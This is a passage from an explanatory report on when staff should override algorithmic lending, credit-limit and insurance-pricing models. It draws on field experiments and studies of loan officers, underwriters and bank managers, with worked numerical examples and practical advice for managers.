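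The true benefit is probably smaller, however. Officers write down family support when it persuades them to approve, but the data omit cases where they refused despite that support. Liu expects this to exaggerate the value of soft information. The agency results may be understated, because the missing refusals probably came from stricter officers.

Personal ties are the clearest danger in the table, but the measure is fairly crude, since two people from the same Chinese province may share very little. In the 2025 version, only 5% of loans had such a tie. Random assignment helps, because officers could not choose to handle an acquaintance's application. But when Chen and colleagues used the officer's total profit as the outcome instead, the hometown effect disappeared, while the effects of remote areas and of pressure to keep up remained.

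The remote-area result concerns the relationship between loan officers and the customer officers who bring in applications. Loan officers have to assess the customer officers but visit them less often in distant provinces, so they are less likely to know if one sends in poor information.

The company deliberately pressured loan officers to keep up with one another by putting a large screen in their meeting room that showed everyone's approvals in real time. In the study, an officer counts as under pressure if, when approving a loan, they had approved fewer loans that day than the median officer had by the same point in the previous week. This was true of 55% of loans in the study's 2025 version.

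The effect was about the same size among loans that never defaulted. On those loans, an officer can do badly on this measure only by setting a lower limit or charging less than the AI proposed. So officers in a hurry seem to have settled for less profitable terms, which a manager who monitors only defaults would not notice. They may have done so because a generous rate ends the discussion quickly.

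### Is it really aversion or fatigue?

Officers contribute less when a borrower already has loans elsewhere. This is the largest effect in the table and the hardest to interpret, because the data are consistent with two explanations. The 2026 version attributes it to algorithm aversion. It argues that a model handles complicated debts better than a person does, so an officer who departs from the model in these cases is ignoring good advice. The 2025 version used the same variable to measure the case's complexity, and attributed the poor results to officers' limited capacity to process it.

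The officers may also have been cautious. This effect, too, was just as strong among loans that did not default, which suggests that officers gave indebted borrowers relatively lower limits or rates. An officer might reasonably set a low limit for somebody who already owes money to three other lenders. If that prevents a default, the study does not count this as a benefit of the officer's decision, because it assumes the borrower would have behaved the same way with a larger loan.

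Asking for documents that the AI has already read might show distrust of the AI, or it might mean that the officer noticed something wrong. Officers also asked for them much less often when a borrower came with a referral, so the requests may partly show that they had little else to go on. Once Chen and colleagues took all the other proxies into account, this effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The case for algorithm aversion therefore rests almost entirely on the borrowers with other loans. (The remedy would differ too. If officers distrust the model, showing them its reasons might help, as a microloan experiment has tested, but it would do nothing for an officer who is rightly cautious.)

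The evidence on fatigue has a similar weakness. The busiest hours were 10 to 11 in the morning and 4 to 5 in the afternoon, but work started at 8, so officers hardly had time to become exhausted before the morning peak. Being rushed seems at least as good an explanation. Huang, Li and colleagues, in *Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion*, found that loan officers with too much to attend to put in less effort, and were quicker to reject low-status applicants and to accept high-status ones without careful review.

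*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) offers better evidence that time of day affects credit decisions. The study covered 26,501 decisions in which 30 credit officers at a large bank chose whether to ease the terms for customers who were struggling to pay. The bank's algorithm had already handled the straightforward requests, and the officers handled 46 of the rest a day on average. A typical request had a 36% chance of approval before 11 a.m. and a chance about four percentage points lower from noon to 2 p.m. The chance recovered in the afternoon and fell again after 5 p.m. Baer and Schnall estimate that applying early-morning standards all day would have led to 569 more approvals, 32 more repaid loans and $509,023 in extra repayments in one month.

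The dollar figure assumes that approval itself made customers more likely to repay. Officers may instead have approved customers who looked more reliable for reasons the bank's data left out. Tired officers at this bank also refused more often because refusing was easier. The Chinese data would miss any harm from such refusals.

Other researchers doubt that decision fatigue is a general phenomenon. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested it on nurses who answer a Swedish medical advice line, and published their hypotheses and method before running the analysis. Nurses late in a shift decided much like nurses who had just started. The researchers did not use time of day as a measure of fatigue, because different patients call at different times. Borrowers may also differ by time of day. Managers who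 want to know whether their own team tires would do better to follow Andersson and colleagues and compare officers who are working at the same hour, some starting their shifts and others finishing.

### When loan quality began to count

Until mid-2024, the officers received a salary and a bonus, and the number of loans they approved was a critical measure of their performance. From 1 July, the company gave equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate on loans each officer had approved in the previous twelve months. The table compares the two halves of the year, in yuan per 100,000 lent.

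| Proxy | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Family support | +204 | +787 |
| Business prospects | +22 | +466 |
| Same province | −1,569 | −306 |
| Customer officer in remote area | −884 | −203 |
| Behind colleagues' loan count | −597 | −937 |
| Loans from other lenders | −1,324 | −1,718 |
| Documents the AI had processed | −353 | −737 |
| Busiest hours | −1 | −603 |
| Around a public holiday | −221 | −846 |

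Officers benefited more from soft information, most clearly about family support, and personal ties did much less damage. Officers who know that a bad loan will count against them have a reason to be firm with someone from home. But signs of aversion and fatigue were associated with bigger losses than before, although the change around holidays could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that judging quality takes more mental effort, which would explain why the busiest hours did no measurable harm in the first half of the year but considerable harm in the second.

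Pressure to keep up with colleagues also became more harmful, even though the researchers class it as an agency problem and the other two agency problems shrank. This matters because the pressure was so common. With the shares from the 2025 version, the improvement on hometown ties was worth about 63 yuan per 100,000 when spread over all loans (5% of them, at 1,263 yuan each), while the worsening under pressure cost about 187 yuan (55%, at 340 yuan each). This rough arithmetic doesn't show whether the officers' total contribution rose or fell after July.

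The change was not a controlled experiment either. The company reorganised some departments at about the same time, and no comparison group of officers kept the old targets. The researchers also excluded 6,791 loans that had not yet ended. More of these probably came from the later months, and the final sample has 11,375 loans from the first half of the year and 7,115 from the second.

Research elsewhere supports the view that volume targets make lending worse. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a lender that moved officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Loan approvals rose by 31%, loan sizes by 15% and defaults by 28%. A manager may therefore meet a volume target and not see the resulting defaults until a year later.

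Adding a default rate to the target, as the Chinese company did, deals with some of this. It also gives officers a new reason to refuse borrowers who look doubtful, including some who would repay, and the company could not have counted these mistaken refusals because it did not keep the applications. A manager in that position should start by keeping them. Another easy step would be to take down the screen with the live ranking, or show it only to the manager, since half of each officer's evaluation still depended on the number of approvals and officers saw the ranking all day.

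Slowing the work down when applications pile up would also help. If officers must think harder about each loan, a manager who doesn't reduce the number they review each day has increased their workload. A team manager may not be able to reduce that number, however. In this case the company set the evaluation policy, and the study does not describe what the officers' immediate managers thought of it or whether they had any say.

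Targets can also distort a decision before anyone overrides it, and an override report would not show this. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) examined almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications and found that officers with volume incentives manipulated ratings even where the model used only hard information, such as income.

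## A microloan experiment: showing reviewers the model's reasons

When reviewers can see why a model made a recommendation, they may overrule it about as often as before but choose better cases to overrule. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, tested this in a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The evaluators approve or refuse individual applications. Managers are relevant only because they might set the rules for overriding the algorithm.

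### Two decisions on every application

Each evaluator first decided alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied how much information evaluators had about the applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale, meaning the main factors behind its recommendation. This produced four combinations.

The journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* reports that in all four, people and the algorithm together did better than either did alone. The researchers counted both correct approvals and correct denials, whereas the Zhejiang small-business lender's records covered only approvals.

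*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, the research page of Tian Lu, one of the experimenters, reports that showing evaluators the model's rationale made working together more valuable when they had rich information and less valuable when they had little. This may be because an evaluator with only a few facts can't check the model's reasons against anything, and so can be persuaded by them without being able to spot a mistake.

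All the evaluators decided alone before they saw the recommendation, so the experiment can't show how much this step contributed. Deciding first may have helped them notice when they disagreed with the recommendation. It also means judging every application twice, which a busy credit team might not have time to do.

### Reasons that contradict each other

Lu said in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that following it was usually sensible. The gains came from a fairly small number of cases where an evaluator corrected its mistake. Showing the rationale did not substantially increase disagreement, but it made the overrides more selective.

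Some invented figures show how that can happen. Suppose the algorithm gets 50 of 1,000 applications wrong. Without seeing the algorithm's reasons, evaluators override 40 recommendations, 22 wrong and 18 right, which leaves 46 errors. With the reasons, they override 42, 30 wrong and 12 right, which leaves 32 errors. The override rate rises only from 4% to 4.2%.

What helped evaluators choose was "self-contradiction", where the factors behind a recommendation appear inconsistent with one another. Imagine a woman who sells snacks from home and applies for a loan of 5,000 yuan. The model starts every applicant at 640 points and requires 600. It gives these reasons for its recommendation:

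| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Income of 3,000 yuan a month | −35 |
| Online shopping of 6,000 yuan a month | −45 |
| Repaid all earlier microloans on time | +20 |

The applicant scores 580, so the model recommends refusal. Low income and heavy spending are each a sensible reason to worry about a borrower, but the combination is odd because someone who earns 3,000 yuan a month can't usually keep spending 6,000 and still repay every loan on time. The evaluator opens the purchase records and finds mostly flour, cooking oil and packaging. The applicant is buying stock for her business, but the model deducted 45 points as if this were personal spending. Without that deduction she scores 625, and the evaluator approves the loan.

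A contradiction is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove the model wrong. If the records had shown online games and cigarettes, the woman might have been living on money from relatives, and refusing the loan might have been right. The contradiction can also come from the explanation. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (2024) points out that explanation methods typically use a second, simpler model to describe the first. The simpler model can leave out how two factors work together.

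Evaluators can also disagree because the model's reasons conflict with their own beliefs. Someone who distrusts people who trade from home will object to many approvals, whether or not those borrowers would repay. Wang and colleagues found that differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions increased disagreement but did not improve the joint decisions. Explanations may aggravate this conflict by making it more visible. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* reports a field experiment in which explanations had this effect on employment counsellors, whose decisions could suffer as a result.

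Just knowing which facts a model uses can help too. The special issue's editors describe experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues on forecasting demand, in which people tended to take a fixed average of their own prediction and the algorithm's. In lending, an officer who expects a 30% chance of default where the model predicts 10% might always settle on 20%. That is too close to the model's estimate if the officer knows about a lawsuit the model has missed, and too far from it if both estimates rest on the same income figure. In the experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm considered reduced this fixed averaging.

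### Too much disagreement

Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. In the invented example, an evaluator who overrode 150 of the 1,000 recommendations could correct 40 of the 50 errors but reverse 110 correct decisions, raising the total number of errors from 50 to 120.

The experiment varied what evaluators could see, and Lu told ASU News that the effect came from their sensitivity to inconsistency, not from scepticism towards AI. The same article describes the loan officers as having been encouraged to evaluate recommendations critically, which a manager could easily take as advice to make the team more sceptical. Telling the team to challenge the model more often, without showing them its reasons, would not replicate the experiment.

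### Fewer good borrowers refused

Lu says that working with the algorithm mainly reduced wrongful refusals of borrowers who would have repaid, without significantly increasing approvals of borrowers who later defaulted. He considers this a gain in fairness, because a wrongful refusal harms someone who qualified for the loan.

The interview gives the direction of these changes but not their size. If a good loan again earns €500 and a bad one loses €5,000, two more defaults would cancel the profit from 20 good borrowers whom the model would have refused, and an increase of two could easily be too small for a statistical test to detect. A lender that wants to copy the result therefore needs to count its own defaults, even if the experiment found no significant increase.

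To count wrongful refusals, the lender could approve a small random sample of the applications it would otherwise refuse and see how many of the loans are repaid. Some will not be, so a team manager would probably need permission from whoever sets the lender's risk limits.

### Seventy facts and an explanation

In a related experiment at a large Asian microloan company, evaluators did better than the machine only when they had both extensive information and the machine's explanations. Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, varied how much information evaluators had, whether they worked with the machine and whether they saw its explanations. The researchers expected people to think more slowly and analytically when they had a harder task and a reasoned example to compare with.

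Some evaluators had 12 facts about each applicant, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. Others had about 60 more, including purchases of alcohol and tobacco, spending on online games, phone use, and how often the applicant visited places such as malls, cinemas and hospitals. The default rates in the table come from *Better together*, a W. P. Carey News article from Lu's business school.

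| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company, before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators with the larger set of facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone with the larger set of facts | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the larger set, plus the AI and its explanations | 3.1% |

Most of the improvement came from replacing the evaluators with the AI, which cut the default rate by 5.4 percentage points. Bringing the evaluators back and showing them the AI's explanations cut it by another 2.1 points, which would mean about 21 fewer defaults per 1,000 approved loans.

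The AI and the evaluators had the same large set of facts, so the evaluators did not need soft information to improve on the AI's decisions. According to *1 + 1 > 2?*, the evaluators connected facts that were new to them with others that had been overlooked, and some of these combinations revealed the AI's mistakes. The snack seller's purchases of flour and packaging would be an example if the AI had counted them without considering what they were for.

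A default rate alone can mislead, though, because a lender can lower it by approving fewer people. Suppose the AI approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 31 default. If evaluators also approve 600, at a default rate of 3.1%, there are 19 defaults. The lender has replaced 12 bad borrowers with good ones and is €66,000 better off, using the figures above. If the evaluators approve only 400 at the same default rate, there are 12 defaults, but the lender also loses 181 good customers. It saves €95,000 and forgoes €90,500, which leaves €4,500 before it pays the evaluators. Lu and Zhang also report that predictions became more accurate, so the evaluators probably did more than refuse doubtful applicants.

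Wang and colleagues found a benefit in all four of their combinations, while Lu and Zhang found that neither extensive information nor explanations alone let people improve on the machine. The choice of outcome may explain some of this difference. An evaluator who approves a good borrower whom the machine wrongly refused makes one more right decision but hardly changes the default rate. Both experiments found that explanations worked best alongside plenty of information, but they are not independent confirmations, since Lu and Zhang worked on both.

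Explanations also helped narrow a gender gap. The AI's decisions were biased because it relied heavily on applicants' online gaming, which is more common among men. W. P. Carey News reports that evaluators who rethought the AI's recommendations tended to reduce this bias. But in another microlending study listed on Lu's research page, Lu, Hu, Huang and Li found that human evaluators favoured women, and that algorithms could reduce the bias in human lending decisions even without being specially designed for fairness. The smaller gap may therefore mean that evaluators judged each applicant better, or that the two biases partly cancelled out.

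### Which cases should go to a person?

Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and having people recheck cases whose features do not form a consistent pattern. The German banks' traffic light system does almost the opposite. It sends applications with no clear answer to an analyst, while a customer with a very low score gets a red light even if their data are contradictory.

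Under the German approach, people review the cases where the model is weakest. But if a case is borderline because the facts are little help in predicting whether the borrower will repay, a person reading the same facts may only be guessing.

A bank could combine the two approaches by also sending an analyst the red cases in which the model's main reasons contradict each other. For example, the system could flag applicants whose recorded spending is far above their recorded income, as the snack seller's was. A manager could test this on a few hundred old applications before asking for a change to the system, although the refused ones would have no repayment record.

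### What a manager can change

Lu advises banks to decide who has authority to override, set rules for when they may do so, and regularly review how overrides affect wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. A credit manager could start by replacing the "reason" box on the override form with questions about which of the model's factors is wrong or missing and what document shows this. A manager can check "Spending is business stock, see receipts" more easily than "applicant seems reliable".

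The rule should not require a contradiction, however. The German couple's severance payment was not in the system, so it could not have contradicted anything there. A bank that allowed overrides only when the model's reasons clashed would refuse the customers whose most important fact is missing from the form.

If the same factor keeps appearing on these forms, the manager also has evidence to challenge the model itself. But the manager may depend on others to display the model's reasons, because a reviewer's screen shows only what its designers or the vendor put there.

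Managers have more control over what they tell reviewers about their role. Lu's research page describes a microlending experiment, run with Ware, Raghu and Shao, that presented evaluators as the primary authority in decisions made with AI. These evaluators processed information more deeply, were more discerning in using the AI's recommendations and felt more responsible. Presenting their role this way did not make their decisions less effective or their work more burdensome, though Lu does not claim there that it made the decisions better.

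Another option is to show the recommendation only to the manager. Lu, Ruan, Song and Zhang tried this with purchasing staff at a Chinese environmental technology firm. When only managers saw the AI's advice, they worked more efficiently, and buyers put in more effort because they faced competition and closer monitoring. When buyers saw the advice, they relied on it too much, made less effort and raised costs. This is rare evidence on managers, but it may not apply to lending, because a loan officer can't make an applicant more creditworthy by trying harder, whereas a buyer can look for a cheaper supplier. Hiding the advice from loan officers would also hide the contradictions that helped evaluators find errors.

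### Beyond small loans

Microloans suit this kind of experiment because they are small and lenders soon learn whether borrowers repay. A manager of business loans or mortgages may wait years to learn whether the team's overrides were right, and each mistake costs far more. Reviewers of those larger loans also have more time to read a long file, which could make explanations more useful.

The evaluators also made the final decision, unlike the front-desk advisers at German banks. Because the algorithm was accurate, they could safely follow it most of the time. A weaker model would make more errors for evaluators to catch, but its reasons might also be less helpful in finding them.

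In an experiment by Lu, Dhillon, Gao and Zhang, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. The researchers varied the share of applications that applicants had written with help from a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. When the share was 15% to 30%, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers and defaults did not change. At 60% to 75%, the applications sounded so alike that evaluators learned less from them, put in less effort and made worse lending decisions.

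## Trade credit, car loans and insurance premiums: whether discretion pays

When a model sets an amount, such as a credit limit or an insurance premium, staff can change it by a little or a lot. In one randomised experiment, suppliers' customers paid more reliably when credit staff could easily adjust the model's limits. In another, car loans earned more when a machine set the terms than when human underwriters did. The two results are easier to reconcile if we consider what information the staff had that the model lacked, and what their employers paid them for.

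### A slider for credit limits

A wholesaler that delivers flour to a bakery and lets it pay next month is giving the bakery a loan, known as trade credit. The wholesaler has to decide how much each customer may owe at once. Some suppliers use Credit2B, an American company that pools its members' payment records with other data. Its model predicts whether a customer will pay late and turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit limit.

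*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports an experiment, run with Credit2B, on 428 of these lenders, which had close to 500,000 customers between them. From the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders saw a slider on each customer's page. It started at the recommended limit, and staff could drag it towards "Conservative" or "Aggressive" if they knew something about the customer that the model didn't. The other lenders still saw a fixed number.

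The slider made overrides easier to get through the lender's controls. Many lenders needed a Credit2B report before they could approve credit. Some had to follow its recommendation strictly, and others needed senior management's approval for anything beyond a small change. Moving the slider changed the limit in the report itself, so the paperwork still matched the decision.

Staff had some discretion even without the slider. Before the experiment, actual lending differed from the recommended limit by about 51% on average in both groups. The slider widened that gap by 18 percentage points. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, rather than human decisions with automated ones.

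Lenders with the slider did not lend more in total. Staff in the experiment made a few large increases and many small cuts. Similarly, if the flour wholesaler's driver reports that the bakery has opened a busy second shop, the credit team might raise the bakery's limit from $20,000 to $30,000 and, having no more money to lend, cut ten other customers' limits by $1,000 each.

Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among the lenders with the slider than among the others. Their customers' average credit score also improved by two to three points more, on a 100-point scale. Both gains came mainly from private companies with no Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter account. For listed companies, and for private companies with such accounts, the extra discretion made no reliable difference to payment. Costello and colleagues suggest that information about these companies that once only a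 supplier would have had is now available to models.

Discretion made payment worse among customers who bought from many suppliers. Staff may have given those customers generous limits to win their business, which can be sensible for a supplier. If goods that cost $7,000 sell for $10,000, and the customer has a 10% chance of never paying, the supplier still expects to make $2,000 on the order. A model trained only to predict late payment would not account for that profit.

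Orders rose 68% more among the lenders with the slider, but this figure is hard to take at face value. It covers two months and relies partly on customers' own projections, and total credit did not grow. The abstract of the published version, Costello, Down and Mehta's *Machine plus man* (2020), also reports larger increases in orders and describes the slider's effects as "more pronounced" in competitive markets.

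It's also unclear whether private knowledge produced the gains. Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, points out that staff made their largest extra changes for newer clients, not for those they had dealt with for years. Costello and colleagues reply that suppliers investigate new customers thoroughly, while the model has few past payments to learn from. Sutherland also considers whether the slider just drew attention to credit limits, since the lenders who received it were sent an email and shown a webinar and a banner about it. If so, a manager might get much the same benefit by asking the team to review its limits, though the effect could wear off.

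The people moving the slider were suppliers' credit staff, so the result carries over best to bank officers who often deal with small firms. It provides little evidence about challenging a model. Credit2B did not save the slider adjustments, so the researchers had to infer them from how much each supplier lent. A manager whose team kept raising bakeries' credit limits would have had no record of those changes to show the company that its model underrated bakeries.

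### A banker's final say

Letting staff change a model's output can also affect how customers respond to it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a study with a large German savings bank that was considering whether to start offering investments in personal loans. A model recommended which loans to invest in, and the bank's advisers saw its advice and had the final say. They changed the advice significantly, but its average quality did not fall.

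The researchers then gave customers money to invest and randomly showed them either the model's advice or the advice that bankers had finalised. Customers followed the bankers' version more closely, especially for riskier loans, and were better off as a result. But they followed it just as closely when the bank described it as purely human advice. A follow-up online experiment suggested that people felt more emotional trust in advice that involved a banker, but found no sign that they thought it was more accurate.

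This is good evidence that a final say need not do harm, but it does not show that the bankers improved the advice. A bank should not treat customers' acceptance as proof that they did, because the bankers' involvement could have persuaded customers to follow the advice even if the bankers had made it worse.

### Car loans and the price of winning

The strongest evidence against discretion comes from a large American lender that buys car loans from dealers. A dealer arranges a loan for the customer, then sells it to whichever lender makes the best offer. The lender's underwriters have to judge the borrower's risk and set terms that will win the loan but still be profitable.

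In 2013 the lender introduced a machine that could do this whole job, and randomly assigned each application to the machine or a human underwriter. According to slides that Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) presented at the Philadelphia Fed, about two million applications from 4,000 dealers led to 140,000 loans. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) report that the machine's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

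For every $10,000 the lender paid for loans, the human underwriters' loans earned about $2,640 and the machine's about $2,910. Interest rates on the machine's loans were 0.44 percentage points higher on average, but the higher earnings didn't simply come from riskier lending, because its borrowers defaulted less often (roughly 21.9% compared with 23.5%).

One likely reason is that the human underwriters underpriced loans to win them. Indarte (2021), who discussed the study at a finance conference, notes that the underwriters earned about $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay tied to how their loans performed. Suppose an underwriter bids on 100 similar loans. At the higher interest rate she wins 12, each worth $1,000 to the lender, and at the lower rate she wins 15, each worth $700. The lower rate raises her per-contract pay by about $123 but leaves the lender $1,500 worse off.

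| | Higher rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|
| Loans won | 12 | 15 |
| Lender's profit | $12,000 | $10,500 |
| Underwriter's commission | $492 | $615 |

The lower rate costs the lender $1,500 and earns the underwriter an extra $123 straight away. The quarterly pay should discourage this, but bad loans take time to show up.

One part of the experiment tests this explanation. To control risk, the lender required an exception and a higher rate when a high-risk borrower wanted a loan worth more than 125% of the car's value. The limit showed human underwriters where they could still compete for risky borrowers without an exception, and they approved a cluster of riskier than usual loans just below it. The machine's loans near the limit had a default rate eight percentage points lower than these after three years, and earned about $750 more per $10,000.

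The other likely reason is complexity. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans, but they did much worse as loans became riskier and harder to predict, while the machine's results stayed fairly stable. This is a problem for lenders that automate the easy cases and send the hard ones to staff. A person can supply a missing fact, such as the German couple's severance payment, but a model may do better when a case is hard because income, debts, bankruptcy history and the car's value interact in complicated ways.

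The study compares only loans that the lender bought, so cheap offers could have made up in volume for what they lost in profit per loan. An early draft, *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020), suggests that this did not happen, because applications were split evenly between humans and the machine and each produced roughly the same number of loans. The data end in 2019, so the study did not test the machine in the pandemic or any other shock that its training data didn't cover.

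The human underwriters worked in place of the model and did not see its recommendations, so they were not overriding it. The experiment is strong evidence against replacing this kind of model with people who earn a fee per contract. It did not test what would happen if the same people could correct the model's offers in a few cases where a dealer had told them something important.

### Predictable adjustments by bank managers

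*Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) looks at managers more directly, although they were doing a reviewer's job. It examines 37,449 risk ratings that 328 managers at a large American commercial bank gave to business borrowers between 2010 and 2018. A points-based scorecard first gave each borrower a preliminary rating from 1 to 15. A manager then looked at the borrower's accounts and softer evidence, such as how its leaders had dealt with past trouble, and set the final rating.

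The managers used their discretion to change about 45% of the ratings, making 10,576 riskier and 6,347 safer. The tilt towards riskier ratings fits their incentives, because the bank judged these managers on how much risk it took, while separate loan officers were responsible for bringing in business.

Harding and Vasconcelos then trained several algorithms to predict the managers' final ratings. The best was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts borrowers using a series of simple questions. Its rating matched the manager's exactly in about 96% of cases. The researchers conclude that the bank could probably process loans faster and more cheaply without managers setting the final ratings.

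That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The algorithm learned to copy managers, including any mistakes they made consistently, so if they were wrong to mark down restaurants, a perfect copy would mark them down too. Defaults were deliberately left out of the study, partly because only 359 borrowers defaulted.

The 96% may also be too high for borrowers who are new to the bank. The 37,449 ratings belong to only 4,414 firms, so each firm appears more than eight times on average. The researchers tested the algorithm on ratings it had not been trained on, but they do not mention keeping all of a firm's ratings together in either the training data or the test data. If the algorithm was trained on a firm's March rating, it could predict the same firm's June rating well without having learned much about how managers think.

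The study also does not show that people can stop gathering soft information, because some of the algorithm's inputs were human assessments, such as a grade for the quality of the borrower's management. But these mattered surprisingly little. Leaving out all the qualitative and categorical data, including the firm's industry, reduced accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points when the algorithm still had the scorecard's rating and the financial data.

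The study does show that most of the managers' adjustments followed a pattern, so the bank could check the common ones against later losses and add those that proved right to the scorecard. Managers would then have time for the cases that don't fit the pattern. In those cases they might know something unusual or might be inconsistent, and the bank can find out which only from how the borrowers later perform.

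### How an underwriter changes an insurance price

Insurers usually start with a technical price, which is meant to cover expected claims, expenses, and a margin for capital and profit. For ordinary car and home insurance, a computer typically sets the final price. For a factory or a fleet of lorries, an underwriter often negotiates with the customer's broker and may charge more or less than the technical price.

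An underwriter's authority normally has limits, such as a maximum sum insured and a maximum discount. An underwriter who can give discounts of up to 10% has to refer a 15% discount to a senior underwriter or the team's manager, and a larger discount may go to the chief underwriter. The underwriting manager therefore has more direct power over prices than most managers have over a credit score, but actuaries, the specialists who estimate insurance risks, usually maintain the model behind the technical price. In much of American business insurance, state regulators also limit how far an insurer can adjust its standard rates for an individual customer.

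The reason for a discount matters more than its size. Suppose the technical price for insuring a furniture factory against fire is €10,000, and the underwriter wants to charge €8,500. The reason might be that the factory has just installed sprinklers that are not yet in the insurer's data, or that a rival insurer has quoted the broker €8,500.

| | Technical price | Discount for sprinklers | Discount to match rival |
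|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | €10,000 | €8,500 | €8,500 |
| Expected claims | €6,000 | €4,500 | €6,000 |
| Expenses | €2,500 | €2,500 | €2,500 |
| Left for capital and profit | €1,500 | €1,500 | €0 |

An underwriter who adjusts the premium for sprinklers is correcting the model. Matching a rival's price gives away the whole margin, because the fire risk hasn't changed. That can still be worthwhile to keep a customer who buys other policies, but a manager should record it as a commercial decision.

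Underwriters' judgements of risk can also vary far more than their managers realise. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an audit of one insurance company in which underwriters independently priced the same realistic cases. The researchers compared pairs of underwriters by dividing the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. Executives typically expect a difference of about 10%. The median in the audit was 55%, equivalent to one underwriter asking for $9,500 and another for $16,700.

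These errors do not cancel out. If the right premium is $13,100, halfway between the two quotes, a customer who gets the low quote will probably accept it, and the insurer is underpaid by $3,600. A customer who gets the high quote will probably go elsewhere, so the insurer earns nothing to offset that shortfall. The car lender faced the same problem, since a dealer was most likely to accept its offer when the underwriter had been too generous.

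The audit compared underwriters with one another, not with a model or later claims. It therefore shows that at least some of the prices were badly wrong, but not which ones or whether a model would have done better. It is also several years old, and underwriters who start from a good technical price should disagree less. A manager can easily test this by giving the whole team the same five files but showing the technical price to only half the members.

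Claims are the better test, but insurers seldom publish what happens to the policies they discount, and there is little public evidence on overrides of newer pricing models. An insurer could run the test itself. If a team sells 200 policies like the factory's at €8,500 each, the model predicts total claims of €1.2 million. Actual claims of about €900,000 would suggest that the underwriters knew something the model had missed, but if claims reached €1.2 million, the discounts would have given away €300,000. Large fires are rare, so one year's figures would prove little. The manager would also want to check how many discounts are set exactly at the 10% limit, since car loans clustered in a similar way just below 125%.

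### What staff know and what they are paid for

Discretion seems most useful where staff regularly learn things that never reach the model. Suppliers talk to small customers, see their orders change and hear why a payment is late. This gives them an advantage over a model that has little data on small private companies. In the car-loan study, dealers sometimes passed on extra information, but the underwriters mostly used figures that were also available to the machine, which combined them better.

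This advantage shrinks as models improve. In a 2014 article on the World Economic Forum's website, an economist argued that loan officers were still valuable alongside an automated model with more than 700 data points on each borrower. That argument is now dated, and so, to a degree, are the results from 2018. Some suppliers kept written comments about their customers, which the slider study treats as a sign of private knowledge. A current language model can read such comments, so staff now add most when they learn something that nobody has written down, or notice that a record is out of date.

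Good information doesn't help much if staff gain from ignoring it. The car-loan underwriters earned a fee for each contract and set generous terms. At the commercial bank, managers who were responsible for risk marked more borrowers down than up. Neither study varied pay at random, so the link between incentives and decisions is only suggestive, but it fits two other findings. Agarwal and Ben-David found that paying loan officers by volume led to larger loans and more defaults, and at the Zhejiang lender, personal ties did less damage once default rates counted towards officers' evaluations.

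Paying people only to avoid losses would make them too cautious, and the factory with new sprinklers would buy its insurance elsewhere. The commercial bank dealt with the conflict by having one person find the customer and another set the rating. An insurer could do something similar for large discounts by having someone with no sales target judge the risk before the underwriter decides how much margin to give up.

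A middle manager can arrange that second look within the team, and can ask for evidence whenever staff claim to have information the model doesn't use. Changing the commission is usually up to someone more senior. If the manager's own bonus also depends on how much business the team wins, the manager has the same reason to approve large discounts as staff have to ask for them.

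## Experiments on deference to automated advice

When a loan officer approves what the model recommends, the file rarely shows whether the officer agreed with the model or just deferred to it. Experimenters can tell which happened because they know the right answers and decide who sees which advice. Their results are more mixed than the term "automation bias" suggests. People do follow bad advice, but in one of the best-known experiments they also rejected a lot of good advice, and attempts to make people more careful have often made no difference overall.

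Most participants were online workers, recruiters or consumers. They judged single cases, as a reviewer does, so the results provide little direct evidence about managers who want to change a model.

### Telling deference from agreement

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as a recommendation to refuse a good customer. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem, such as a fraudulent payment, because the system did not flag it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) distinguish the same two errors in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research on advanced AI.

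How often people agree with a system is a poor measure of either error. If an officer is right 72% of the time and a model 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in about 61% of cases even if the officer never sees the model's advice.

A better test compares people who get advice with people who get none. Suppose officers without advice get 30% of applications wrong. Officers who see a model's advice get 45% wrong when the model is wrong and 15% wrong when it is right. Automation bias is the increase caused by bad advice, about 15 errors per 100 cases in which the model is wrong. But if the model is right nine times in ten, the advice still reduces total errors despite this bias, from 300 to 180 per 1,000 applications.

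Errors of omission are harder to study. The three largest experiments below attached a recommendation, a value or a decision to every case, so they mainly measured errors of commission. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports that recruiters at the recruitment firm Jobindex supplement the system's recommendations with their own searches, which gives them a chance to find people it overlooked. A fraud team could similarly check a sample of payments that set off no alert.

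### Recruiters with better and worse AI

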